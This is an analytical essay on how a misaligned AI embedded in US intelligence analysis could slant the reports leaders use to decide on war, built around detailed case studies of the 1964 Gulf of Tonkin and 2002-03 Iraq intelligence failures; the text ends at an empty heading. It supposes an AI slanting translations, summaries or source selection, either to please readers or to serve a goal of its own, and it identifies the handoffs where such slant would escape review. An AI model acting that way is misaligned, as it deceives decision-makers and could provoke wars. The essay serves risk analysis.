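# How a misaligned AI embedded in intelligence analysis could steer war decisions

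## What would it mean for a misaligned AI to slant intelligence?

Intelligence analysts turn information about foreign governments, armies and armed groups into reports that a country's leaders use to make decisions. In the United States, 18 agencies and offices share this work, coordinated by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* lists their customers as the president, the National Security Council, the heads of departments and agencies, senior military commanders and Congress. None of these people can sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles in person, so they delegate their senses, and much of their sense-making, to an intelligence service, as Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst) describes it in *AI and Expertise*.

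In April 2026, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a CIA report that AI had produced with no human involvement. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. If such a system had aims that its developers and users did not intend, it could slant the information a government uses to decide whether to go to war. Human mistakes can also produce faulty intelligence, as they did before the American escalation in Vietnam that followed a reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, and before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

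### From an intercepted call to the president's desk

Suppose a foreign general phones a subordinate to say that the missile units must be in position by Friday, and an American listening station records the call. The recording is *signals intelligence*, which comes from intercepted communications and electronic emissions. If an agent, a defector or an asylum seeker had passed on the same words, they would be *human intelligence*, which comes from people. Either way, the general's words are at first *raw reporting*, meaning a single intercept, source report or image that no analyst has yet interpreted. The president eventually reads *finished intelligence*, an analysed and reviewed report written for policymakers.

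The CIA's short public primer, *The intelligence cycle*, divides the process between the two into planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. A finer division is more useful here, because at each handover somebody passes on less information than they had.

The call first reaches the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects and processes signals intelligence. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes an NSA program that identifies speakers and automatically translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sort through millions of communications and concentrate on the relevant fraction. If a call isn't selected, nobody later in the process will notice that it is missing. If it is selected, a language analyst transcribes and translates it. An NSA job notice lists those duties, and the official task list in CISA's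 *Multi-Disciplined Language Analysis* adds a quality review of the transcribed or translated material. Suppose the general's verb can mean "parked at the site" or "ready to fire", and the translator picks one. Most people who handle the call after that will read English text. They will not hear the general's tone, and they will not know about the other meaning unless the translator wrote it down.

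The next step is *source vetting*, which means checking that a source had the access claimed, is reliable and is not under someone else's control. For an intercept, an analyst asks whether this general would know about missile orders and whether he suspected that someone was listening. Human sources are harder to vet because the officers who handle them guard their identities, so an analyst in another agency usually works from a brief description of the source's access and track record. Doubts about a source can get lost at this stage. *Case Study: Iraq*, by the Robb-Silberman commission, which investigated the Iraq failure for President George W. Bush, describes serious doubts about one important source that were known inside the agencies before the war. Those doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, even while he was trying to remove questionable claims from a speech.

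An analyst with access to every type of collection now compares the call with satellite images of the missile base, an attaché's report and the local press. This is *fusion*, combining reports from different sources and agencies into one picture, and it takes a good deal of judgment. If the images show the launchers still in their sheds, the general may have been talking about an exercise, or the army may be hiding its preparations. The analyst settles on an answer and writes it up, leaving out most of the reasoning. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* complains that, in finished reports generally, the alternative hypotheses and source biases that an analyst weighed "do not travel with the document". The commercial practitioners who wrote it are promoting their own method of recording such things, so they have a reason to stress the loss. But the Robb-Silberman commission, which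 had access to the agencies' files, reached a similar verdict on Iraq, finding that analysts had not told policymakers how little evidence supported their inferences.

The translator's choice of verb can also reach decision-makers without being compared with other types of intelligence, such as satellite images. ODNI notes that a report may rest on a single type of collection, and NSA's *Intelligence and Foreign Intelligence Analysis* describes its analysts' own reports as intelligence for policymakers and commanders.

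Analysts draft different products depending on the reader and the time available. The *President's Daily Brief* (PDB) is the short collection of intelligence articles that the president receives each day. ODNI coordinates and delivers it with contributions from the CIA and other agencies, according to the government's explainer *What is the PDB?* A *National Intelligence Estimate* (NIE) is the agencies' joint formal assessment of a question. Its most widely read lines are its *key judgments*, headline conclusions that usually carry a stated level of confidence. In the opening key judgment of the 2007 estimate on Iran, reproduced in CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003.

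Review differs greatly between these two products. For an NIE, one or more analysts write a draft for the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI. *National Intelligence Estimates*, a guide from the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, describes the review that follows. Agency representatives go through the text line by line, assign a confidence level to each key judgment and discuss the quality of the sources with the people who collected the material. The agency heads then approve the document. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that a dissenting agency can have its view printed alongside the main one. In principle, this review is the most demanding check in the process.

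An estimate relies heavily on earlier analysis. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, who observed that the drafters of an estimate are usually the same analysts whose earlier work it draws on, and that they mainly compile old judgments and debate disagreements. If "ready to fire" has appeared in several agencies' papers for two months, the analysts may treat it as agreed and not debate it. Tight deadlines can also limit scrutiny. The agencies produced the 2002 estimate on Iraq in about four weeks. The process also depends on agencies taking part. Two US officials said in *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, a news report, that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the council in 2025, though another official said it had since resumed on some.

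The daily brief moves much faster. *First Callers* (Treverton, 2013), a history published by the CIA's study centre, describes the routine of about 1995. Staff met early in the morning to choose items for the next day, then canvassed offices for contributions until late afternoon. By 8 p.m. they had a draft ready for the head of CIA analysis and the director, who might read it at home off a secure fax. Editors kept changing the text through the night. It was ready by 5:30 a.m., and briefers carried it to its readers over the next few hours. William Webster, director from 1987 to 1991, recalled reading the night draft before bed and catching up on the changes during the car ride to the White House. Reviewers on that timetable can test the logic and the prose, but they are very unlikely to replay a recording.

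In The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*, Beth Sanner, who ran the daily brief for ODNI before she briefed President Trump in his first term, lists questions she wanted her staff to ask when reviewing articles, including whether a dissent was valid and whether an article's line matched the previous line. Checking for consistency is sensible, since a president should know when the agencies have changed their minds. But it also makes a slanted article look sound if earlier articles had the same slant.

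The last step is the briefing, where the text may shrink again. Trump did not read the document, so Sanner briefed him aloud two or three times a week, for half an hour to an hour, and merged several items into one connected story. Even presidents who do read it get very little per topic. The Robb-Silberman commission found that the articles' brevity left little room to express doubt, that their headlines left none, and that a run of articles from one source could look like repeated confirmation. But the briefing is also the one point at which the reader can answer back. Under George H. W. Bush, national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and his deputy Robert Gates met the briefers before the president did and demanded the evidence for pieces they doubted. Treverton reports that they could be fierce. However, they could question only the article in front of them, which was six handovers removed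 from the general's verb.

### How an AI system could acquire aims nobody chose

A *misaligned AI* is a system whose behaviour serves aims other than those its developers and users intend. An "aim" here means a tendency for the system's outputs to push toward the same result across many different situations, and does not imply feelings or consciousness.

Such aims can arise without anyone planting them, because developers train a language model rather than write out its behaviour rule by rule. They first adjust its internal settings until it predicts text well. Then they have it produce answers, score them (using human raters, or a second model trained to imitate raters) and adjust the settings to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This training rewards whatever looks good to the trainer, which is close to what the trainer wants but not identical to it.

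The two can differ when raters cannot see everything that matters. For example, a company might train a model to summarise foreign-language intercepts, using raters who have three minutes for each summary and cannot read the original. The raters will tend to score a crisp summary with a firm conclusion above one that sets out two possible readings of a verb. Training then teaches the model to sound firm, so the company builds an overconfident summariser without intending to.

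The other gap would remain even if the raters never made a mistake, because different aims can earn identical scores. A model that aims to inform its reader and a model that aims to win the reader's approval will write the same reports as long as accurate reports please people. Their reports will differ only when the truth is unwelcome, and the training may have included few such occasions, or none that resemble the eve of a war. Trainers have to infer a model's aim from the behaviour they observe, which may fit several aims. Good scores therefore cannot rule out that a model is seeking approval, though this does not establish that any system now in an intelligence agency is doing so.

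### Slant, error and the decision for war

*Slant* is a consistent lean in one direction in what a report says, stresses or leaves out. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out, slanted errors add up as reports accumulate. Suppose two translation systems each handle 1,000 calls. The first gets 60 wrong, making the speaker sound more hostile than he was in 30 and less hostile in the other 30. The second gets only 20 wrong, but makes the speaker sound more hostile in all 20. The second system is more accurate, at 98 percent against 94. But an analyst tracking whether hostility is rising will get roughly the right total from the first system and 20 false alarms from the second.

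Random error can also do great harm, since one wrong verb in one decisive call may be enough. But the definition means that nobody can recognise slant from a single report. A slanted report may contain no false sentences if the system slanted it by choosing which calls to pass on and which caveat to drop from the summary. The definition also doesn't specify a cause. Human analysts slant reports when they are too attached to a theory. An AI system might lean toward whatever its reader seems to believe (*sycophantic slant*) or toward an outcome that serves an aim of its own (*strategic slant*), and the report could look the same in all three cases.

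Steering a war decision here means changing a factual belief that the decision depends on. A president and a chain of military commanders make the decision, partly based on what they believe about a few matters of fact, such as whether an attack took place, whether the other side has a certain weapon, and what it intends to do. The AI fires no weapons and gives no orders. It could steer the decision toward war or away from it, for example by playing down real preparations for an attack.

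Treverton quotes Scowcroft as saying that decision-makers take facts "pretty much wholesale", trust interpretation somewhat less, and often treat predictions as one opinion among several. In the case of the general's call, the president would be sceptical of a forecast that the general will attack on Friday, and would probably ask pointed questions about it. A statement that the general ordered his missile units to be ready to fire would be accepted as fact, even though it rests on a choice between two meanings of what he said on the phone. If Scowcroft was right, a small change early in the process could affect a decision more than a bold claim near the end.

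At which of these steps would the fewest people have the time, skill and original material to catch a consistent slant? And how likely is an AI system to slant its work on purpose, toward a goal of its own? The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. A step that nobody checks is dangerous even if no system has a hidden goal, because flattery and ordinary bias can enter there too. And a system with a hidden goal would have little opportunity to slant translations if people still compared every one with the recording.

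## What went wrong with the Gulf of Tonkin intelligence in 1964?

On 4 August 1964, American analysts intercepted a North Vietnamese naval message containing the phrase *hanh quan*, which can mean a military operation but also a long march or movement (for a boat, a voyage). One listening post read it as an operation and warned two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin that North Vietnam might attack them that night. The destroyers fired at radar contacts for about two hours, and before the day ended in Washington, President Lyndon Johnson had ordered air strikes on North Vietnam. Nobody had attacked the ships, as the NSA historian Robert Hanyok concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* from 122 signals intelligence reports, along with messages, watch notes and interviews. NSA printed his study in a classified journal in 2001 and released it in 2005.

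North Vietnam had attacked one of the ships two days earlier, which made the warning easy to believe. The destroyer *Maddox* was on a Desoto patrol, collecting signals intelligence along the coast, while South Vietnamese commandos raided the same coast under a covert American programme. On the afternoon of 2 August, three torpedo boats pursued the *Maddox*. Intercepted orders had forewarned the crew, who fired first. Jets from the carrier *Ticonderoga* joined the fight, and all three boats returned home damaged. The *Maddox* was hit by a single bullet. Johnson sent Hanoi a protest note, and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, joined the patrol. American analysts now had an example of the radio traffic during a North Vietnamese attack, in which coastal stations tracked the target, shore commands sent orders, and the boats talked to one another. North Vietnam also had damaged torpedo boats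 to salvage, including T-333 and T-336.

### One message, two readings

On 4 August a Marine unit at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted a message that its analysts read as an order for three boats, including T-333, to prepare for military operations that night. They had only the first part of the message, which named no target and, unlike the messages of 2 August, did not mention an enemy. The Marines inferred the target from recent events. They sent a Critic, the most urgent type of message in the signals intelligence system, about possible operations planned against the Desoto patrol. In a follow-up 25 minutes later, they called the plans imminent, though only "possibly" aimed at the ships.

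Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers from the *Maddox*, did not know that the Marines had supplied the target themselves. An hour after the follow-up, he told his superiors that he had information indicating an imminent attack by torpedo boats, omitting the word "possibly."

A Navy station at San Miguel, in the Philippines, had the same intercept. Its translators read it as an instruction to supply T-333 with fuel, which fitted an earlier message in which naval headquarters in Haiphong had asked about refuelling it. They titled their version as the replenishment of a vessel and sent it two grades of urgency below a Critic. It came out some two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing, and more than seven hours after the Marines' alert. Each station had graded the message's urgency by its own reading of it, so the alarming version went out hours before the routine one.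 Hanyok thinks the exactness of each translation matters less than the fact that San Miguel's analysts saw a refuelling job where Phu Bai's saw an attack.

Phu Bai's analysts then undercut their own alert. Almost as the destroyers opened fire, they reported that T-333 and T-336 needed a tow to port, and that T-333 would apparently not take part in any military operations. NSA headquarters could have cautioned everyone who had received the Critic, but didn't. In a summary that evening, its analysts conceded that later messages suggested none of the three boats had taken part, and proposed that the attackers had come from the southern fleet, which had a base at Quang Khe. No intercept supported this. Hanyok calculated that boats from Quang Khe would have had to travel about 58 percent faster than their top speed to be where the *Maddox* first detected them, and the patrol boats permanently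 stationed there carried no torpedoes.

### Two hours of firing

The destroyers' crews, meanwhile, were expecting torpedo boats and thought they detected them in every direction. The sea was rough, and each ship had an important radar out of action. Contacts appeared on the screens for a few sweeps and vanished. The sonar operators reported more than two dozen torpedoes, but Herrick and his officers eventually realised that the rudders were reflecting propeller noise whenever the ships turned hard. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot, flew low over the scene for more than 90 minutes and saw no boats, according to a history of the night published by the U.S. Naval Institute. But some sailors believed they had seen torpedo wakes, a searchlight or the cockpit lights of a boat.

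Within an hour of the last shots, Herrick, the commander, reported that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful" and suggested a complete evaluation before further action. He later wrote that he was certain the first ambush was genuine, but that what followed was confusing. Washington had his mixed account of the battle and reports from pilots who had seen no enemy.

### Two comrades become two ships

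During the firing, the San Miguel station intercepted two short messages four minutes apart. The first, as the station translated it, said the North Vietnamese had shot at two aircraft, damaged at least one and "sacrificed two comrades". The second said witnesses had seen enemy aircraft fall into the sea and thought an enemy vessel might be damaged. NSA issued a single translation, which said the North Vietnamese had shot down two planes in the battle area and "sacrificed two ships". It looked to readers in Washington like the enemy's own report on the battle that had just ended.

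Hanyok thinks NSA's analysts probably joined the two intercepts by mistake. San Miguel later supplied the file number of the second, which shows that it was a separate message. Hanyok believes the first concerned casualties from 2 August, while the second described flares and star shells that people on the coast or in boats nearby saw on the night of 4 August. He found no explanation for the change from "comrades" to "ships", and the original Vietnamese text is missing from NSA's archive.

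The information in the first message was also probably too old to describe the outcome of the fight. The North Vietnamese logged the message for transmission about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, when the supposed battle had almost another hour to run. The information had probably come to Haiphong from another station, and somebody had to write it up, encrypt it by hand and send it before Haiphong could pass it on. The original report therefore probably dates from around the first shot or earlier. NSA's translation omitted both the logged time and the time of interception, so a reader could see only when NSA had released it, which was well after the firing ended.

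Fewer than ten people staffed the NSA watch centre that handled the crisis. They worked shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were only a year or two out of language school. Several analysts were unsure whether the message was about that night's events. Hanyok, drawing on an interview with one of the linguists, describes the choice as an analytic "coin toss". They decided that it was, because it had been intercepted during the hours of the battle. A closer check of the timing would have shown that the message was too early. As far as Hanyok can tell, nobody at NSA made these doubts clear to Pentagon officials.

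### The strike order, hour by hour

Accounts of that afternoon in Washington can differ by an hour. Hanyok labels his Washington times Eastern Standard Time, five hours behind Greenwich, but in August the capital was on daylight time, four hours behind. He puts Johnson's approval of a strike at about 1400 and NSA's release of the translation at 1433. The translation's Greenwich time was 1933, which was 1533 at the Pentagon.

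His 1400 is harder to convert, because some of his "standard" times are evidently daylight times. He has the first warning reaching Washington at 0740, which matches the Greenwich time of Phu Bai's follow-up only if it is daylight time. He also has Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, phoning the president at 0925, close to the 9:12 call that *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 4 August 1964*, by Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, records. Either way, Johnson approved the strike before NSA issued the translation, by an hour and a half if 1400 is daylight time and by about half an hour if it is standard time.

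| Washington daylight time, 4 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 0715 | Phu Bai sends its first alert |
| 1040 | The destroyers open fire; Phu Bai reports that two of the torpedo boats need a tow |
| 1235 | The firing ends |
| 1327 | Herrick's doubts reach Washington |
| About 1400 (possibly 1500) | Johnson approves a strike |
| 1438 | San Miguel issues its refuelling translation |
| 1533 | NSA issues the "two ships" translation |
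| 1608 | McNamara asks the Pacific commander whether there was an attack at all |
| 1723 | The Pacific commander tells the Pentagon that the translation has convinced him |
| 2336 | Johnson announces the strikes on television |

*A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (Hanyok, 2006) cites a study that the Joint Chiefs of Staff commissioned in 1965, whose author had access to all the records. After Johnson approved the strike, McNamara kept the aircrews ready but did not want to launch until he was sure what had happened. In the 1608 call, Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, admitted a "slight possibility" that there had been no attack and recommended waiting. San Miguel's translation, which had "comrades", was part of the reason for doubt. Then Sharp received NSA's translation, which had "ships" instead, and told the Pentagon that it "pins it down better than anything so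 far". McNamara let the strike go ahead. NSA's translation did not prompt Johnson's decision, but it removed the main reason for holding back. This does not establish whether he would have struck without it.

McNamara and the Joint Chiefs had listed five pieces of evidence that afternoon:

1. A searchlight had lit up the *Turner Joy* as automatic weapons fired on her.
2. One destroyer's crew had seen cockpit lights.
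3. A North Vietnamese boat had shot at two US aircraft.
4. North Vietnam had announced that it had "sacrificed" two boats.
5. Sharp had determined that the attack was real.

The five pieces of evidence were far from independent. The first two came from crews who had received the Phu Bai alert warning them to expect an attack. The third and fourth came from the same NSA translation. The fifth, Sharp's judgment, also relied on that translation by the time the strike went ahead.

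### What NSA's summaries left out

On 6 August NSA issued a summary claiming that the intercepts "irrefutably" showed North Vietnamese boats had engaged in preplanned combat. McNamara found it insufficient for his purposes. NSA staff looked again, found no intercepts from the period leading up to the attack, and asked every field station for whatever it had. The intercept team on the *Maddox* replied that it had no Morse traffic proving an attack and almost no voice traffic. The same network of stations had followed the fight of 2 August through tracking reports, orders and relayed messages. Also on 6 August, NSA translated a North Vietnamese review of the recent fighting, which no later evaluation used. The review covered 2 August and the American air strikes of 5 August but contained nothing about the night of 4 August.

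Hanyok estimates that NSA kept nearly 90 percent of the relevant signals intelligence out of its summaries and its final report, an October 1964 chronology. The chronology used six of the 59 reports relevant to the supposed attack, and all six could suggest aggressive intent. The other 53 included reports on the salvage work and orders for North Vietnamese boats to stay away from the Americans.

Some of the intelligence included in the summaries had changed meaning. A North Vietnamese merchant ship had reported two single-propeller aircraft, probably American, coming to investigate it. NSA's first summary described them as two "bombers" that had apparently shadowed the destroyers. San Miguel had translated an instruction about what T-333 must do "when" it met the enemy. NSA's third summary instead stated that a man named Khoai, probably the torpedo boats' squadron commander, "had met the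 enemy". Neither summary cited the original report, so a sceptical reader could not have looked it up.

Field stations issued many of the translations in the omitted 90 percent two to four days after the crisis, in response to NSA's late request, so most of them could not have changed the strike order. Their omission mattered more for the later inquiries. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee investigated in 1968, it received the contents of the October chronology but not the other reports.

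Hanyok attributes the selection to a wish to support the Navy's claim that North Vietnam had attacked its ships. He says there was no conspiracy and nobody manufactured intercepts. (The U.S. Naval Institute's history credits him with finding that some signals were "falsified", which goes further than his article does.) By his account, most people in the NSA watch centre believed in the attack and explained away what didn't fit. Nearly every questionable choice still favoured the conclusion that an attack had happened.

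### Giles's rebuttal and Hanyok's reply

Senior NSA officials had tried to block the release of Hanyok's study, according to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005). Days after the release, Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy and records, wrote a rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepts that there was no attack and finds the argument that NSA merged two messages convincing, but he denies that NSA mishandled, skewed or withheld the intelligence.

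Giles calls the Marines' assumption prudent, since most commanders would rather have a false warning than none. That is a fair defence of sending the alert, but not of leaving it uncorrected. His better argument is that NSA sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). One manager recalled that officials "downtown" wanted all the intercepts so that they could do their own analysis. On this account, nobody hid the contrary evidence. But an official with a few hours to decide would have had to collect the separate reports, notice that they conflicted and work out which to believe. NSA's summaries were little help.

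Giles and Hanyok also disagree about the word "comrades". Johnson recalled in his memoirs that experts had told him "two comrades" could mean two boats or two men. Giles takes this as proof that NSA passed its uncertainty on to the president. Hanyok replies that the Vietnamese is unambiguous, because *dong chi* means comrade and *tau* means boat. San Miguel and NSA headquarters had issued contradictory translations, and the experts could have settled the matter by checking the original text. Instead, they told the president that one word had two meanings. I think Hanyok has the better argument, if only because the text was so easy to check, and a misdescribed doubt was of little use to the president.

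Giles suggests that NSA destroyed the missing Vietnamese text under its ordinary rules for raw material, or passed it to the DIA. Hanyok answers that the missing items are numbered reports and their attachments, which NSA normally kept. Giles also describes the October chronology as an internal history with very few readers, but Hanyok points to an August 1964 memorandum proposing it as a joint review by NSA and the DIA.

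Giles also argues that the strike rested mainly on eyewitnesses, and he quotes McNamara as telling the Senate that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor". Hanyok shows from the transcript that Senator Stuart Symington spoke those words and McNamara agreed with them. This correction only partly weakens Giles's argument, because McNamara had also just answered "yes" when Symington asked whether he would have reached the same conclusions without the intercepts. But McNamara gave that testimony more than three years later, and the record of the afternoon itself shows that he waited until the translation arrived.

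Hanyok admits that he has no document proving intent, but infers it from the pattern of missing texts, changed words and one-sided selection. The historian Edwin Moïse, whose book on the incident draws on interviews and government records, calls the original report of an attack "a genuine mistake". That explanation fits the events of 4 August, when a few tired people had hours to make sense of fragments, much better than it fits the October chronology, which NSA had two months to check.

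Sorted by task, one of which (translation) NSA now partly automates, the failures were these:

- Translation: Phu Bai read a voyage as an attack, and NSA turned comrades into ships.
- Prioritising: the alarming reading went out more than seven hours before the harmless one.
- Fusion: NSA joined two unrelated messages, and officials counted the result as more than one piece of evidence.
- Labelling: NSA left off the times that would have exposed the mismatch with the battle.
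- Summarising: the reports that pointed to an attack went in, and most of the rest stayed out.
- Correction: nobody withdrew the first alert after Phu Bai's own analysts had contradicted it.

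## What went wrong with the Iraq weapons intelligence in 2002 and 2003?

The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks circulated in American intelligence for three years before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003. There was far more time to judge it than the single afternoon officials had for the Tonkin intercepts, but it was still false. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no evidence that Iraq had or was developing such vehicles. It concluded that two suspicious trailers captured that spring were almost certainly built to generate hydrogen.

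The agencies got most of their October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons wrong. Most agencies judged that Iraq wanted a batch of aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but the tubes matched ones it had already declared for rockets. The claim about mobile laboratories is the easiest to follow from first interview to final speech, because nearly all of it came from one man. The Robb-Silberman commission traced that claim through the agencies' files in *Case Study*. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

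### A source the CIA could not question

In November 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. According to the National Security Archive, he told Germany's foreign intelligence service about secret Iraqi weapons plants, and the service shared his account with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in the spring of 2000. He claimed to have worked on seven mobile production units, and to have been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. American agencies knew him by the codename Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT, the DIA's human intelligence service, sent out almost 100 reports from him. (The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) puts the number that the committee received at 112.)

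Curveball's words went through at least two translations. He spoke English and Arabic in the interviews, the Germans kept their record in German, and Defense HUMINT officers translated that record into English. Even a remark he made in English could therefore reach the CIA in different words. A CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the process had led to some misunderstandings. Curveball had made up his story, but the translations gave analysts an innocent explanation for any contradictions in it. The DIA's own biological weapons analysts warned in an evaluation that "reporting inconsistencies" were compromising his value. When the committee asked about the evaluation, the Defense HUMINT officer responsible for his reports could not recall it.

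The Germans refused to let the Americans question Curveball, saying he would not speak to them. That made vetting him harder, but Defense HUMINT didn't attempt it. One of its officials told the commission that the service was only a "conduit" for the reports, and that a source counted as validated if analysts believed what he said. Analysts can check from a desk whether a story is consistent, technically possible and plausible for someone in the source's position, but it takes operations officers to find out whether he ever held that position, why he is talking and whether somebody controls him. A chemical engineer who had read the open literature could pass the analysts' test without having seen a mobile laboratory.

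There were early warnings about Curveball himself. In May 2000 a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA became the only American intelligence official to meet him before the war. The specialist noticed that Curveball was badly hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had given his lack of English as a reason for refusing meetings. By early 2001 the Germans were describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA it believed much of his reporting, but some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

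Satellite images also cast doubt on the story. They showed a wall across the path that the trailers supposedly used at one site, which two foreign services pointed out in 2001. The CIA's analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. When images failed to show mobile units at a site that another source had named, the analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding them. The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had concealed much of its weapons work before the 1991 Gulf War. But this reasoning meant that no photograph could count against the claim, because analysts could always attribute missing trailers to concealment.

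The strongest evidence against Curveball came from his former supervisors, his relatives and his travel records. These showed that he had lost his job in 1995, when the secret programme supposedly began, and was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. American investigators could hardly have collected all this before the war, while Saddam Hussein was in power, but they did have the images of the wall. When the Germans finally gave the CIA access to Curveball in March 2004, its interviewers asked him about the site's layout, and he could not explain the discrepancy. The CIA withdrew his reporting that May.

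### Three more sources with one report each

Three other human sources appeared to support Curveball. Each had provided one report.

The first was another asylum seeker, who told Defense HUMINT in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making biological weapons. He retracted the claim in October 2003, but Defense HUMINT never corrected or recalled the original report. Another source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. Details about him are classified, but the commission counts him among the sources that proved problematic.

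The last of the three came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. The DIA officer who interviewed him in early 2002 suspected that someone had coached him and that he was embellishing. Defense HUMINT nevertheless described him as reliable in the report it distributed, and noted that he had passed a polygraph test. The report covered only mobile *research* laboratories, as the Senate Intelligence Committee points out, so even if true, it would not have confirmed the production plants Curveball described.

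The CIA and a foreign service soon judged the man a fabricator. In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice to that effect, but it did not recall his report. The computer system did not link the report to the notice, so an analyst who opened the report saw no warning. To avoid using it, the analyst had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his, which was not always obvious from the text. By July analysts were citing the report again, and it appeared in the NIE in October and in Powell's speech in February 2003.

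In the estimate, the agencies attributed the claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources. That was literally true, but it concealed that Curveball had supplied roughly 100 reports and the other three sources one each. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that without Curveball, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy components.

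CIA analysts also thought photographs supported Curveball's account. The images showed the sites he had named, with buildings that could house the trailers he described, but no trailers. A CIA operations officer later objected that such evidence proved only that Curveball had been to the sites, not what happened there.

Curveball's reports on biological weapons also contributed to analysts' confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme. Then they saw Curveball's reporting and reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

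Allied governments could not provide a reliable check either, because intelligence services often share reports without identifying the source. Several services may unknowingly rely on the same person and then treat their agreement as confirmation. The commission thinks the extensive sharing of reports and analysis helps explain why Western services seemed so unanimous about Iraq.

### From "cannot confirm" to "has"

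As the reports accumulated, the agencies' wording about biological weapons hardened.

| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Joint assessment by the agencies | "We cannot confirm" production, though credible reporting from a single source suggests it |
| October 2001 | Paper by the CIA's weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| July 2002 | CIA judgment sent to senior policymakers | Baghdad "has" transportable production facilities, "according to defectors" |
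| Late September 2002 | Testimony by George Tenet, the CIA director | "We know" Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons (high confidence) |
| October 2002 | Public version, known as the White Paper | All key parts of the programme "are active", without the words "we judge" |

The December 2000 assessment was less cautious than its most quoted phrase suggests, because the analysts who wrote it already leaned toward believing the source. But they disclosed that there was a single source and that nobody had confirmed his claims. The later wording omits both facts. New evidence can explain little of the change after October 2001, since almost all of Curveball's reports were out by then and one of the sources who seemed to back him had been exposed as a fabricator.

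A better explanation is what the commission calls "layering", in which analysts base one judgment on another without carrying over the doubts about the first. The biological section of the estimate was largely a compilation of material from an unfinished update to the December 2000 worldwide estimate, a CIA paper written to support testimony by Tenet, and the testimony itself. Each of these already contained a conclusion about Curveball. Anyone who checked the new draft against them would have found that it matched.

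The agencies left a hedge out of the estimate's key judgments. Near the top of those judgments, they stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. In the biological section, they wrote instead that "we assess" Iraq has some biological agents. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that, in retrospect, the key judgment needed the same caveat. The estimate was 90 pages long, which encouraged readers to rely on the key judgments alone.

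The agencies also described Curveball in the estimate as a defector they "deemed credible". They apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would think he was reliable. The estimate did not warn them that American intelligence had never had direct access to him or that the Germans found him hard to handle.

The public White Paper made stronger claims than the classified estimate. The White House had asked for a public paper in May 2002, before any classified estimate existed, and officials worked on the two in parallel before trying to harmonise them. In the public version, they removed "we judge" from two main statements about biological weapons, which presented opinions as facts. They also added that Iraq could use such weapons "potentially against the U.S. Homeland", which the matching classified judgment did not say. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr,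 2004) reports the Senate committee's overall verdict that the agencies had either overstated the estimate's main judgments or made them without support from the underlying intelligence.

### An estimate in three weeks

Senator Richard Durbin requested the estimate on 9 September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, and the agencies had a deadline of 1 October. The officer in charge testified that they had finished it in three weeks. An estimate normally takes months, including at least a month for review and coordination.

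The schedule left time for only one long coordination session instead of the usual several. A joint committee of nuclear specialists that often advises on such estimates tried to meet beforehand but failed. A CIA chemical weapons analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that she would have liked to reread the draft after all the agencies had made their changes. A State Department analyst admitted that the agencies had not coordinated the key judgments adequately, and thought that with more time the judgments would have better reflected the underlying text.

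The haste was partly avoidable. On 22 July the Senate committee's chairman had requested an estimate that would have included Iraq's weapons programmes, but the CIA's congressional office never passed the request to the officers responsible for that subject. One of them told the commission that he could have started work on it then.

Both inquiries nevertheless concluded that the deadline did not change the main judgments. Most of the analysts the Senate committee interviewed agreed, though they had an interest in defending their long-held conclusions. The inquiries are probably right about the mobile laboratories, because more meetings would have helped only if different people had attended. The people coordinating the estimate did not know how heavily the biological section relied on one source, or that another source was a known fabricator. The CIA's operations officers, who had the strongest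 doubts about Curveball, did not realise how much the analysts depended on him. The National Intelligence Council has since required agencies to verify the reliability of their sources when it uses them in an estimate.

### Headlines for the president

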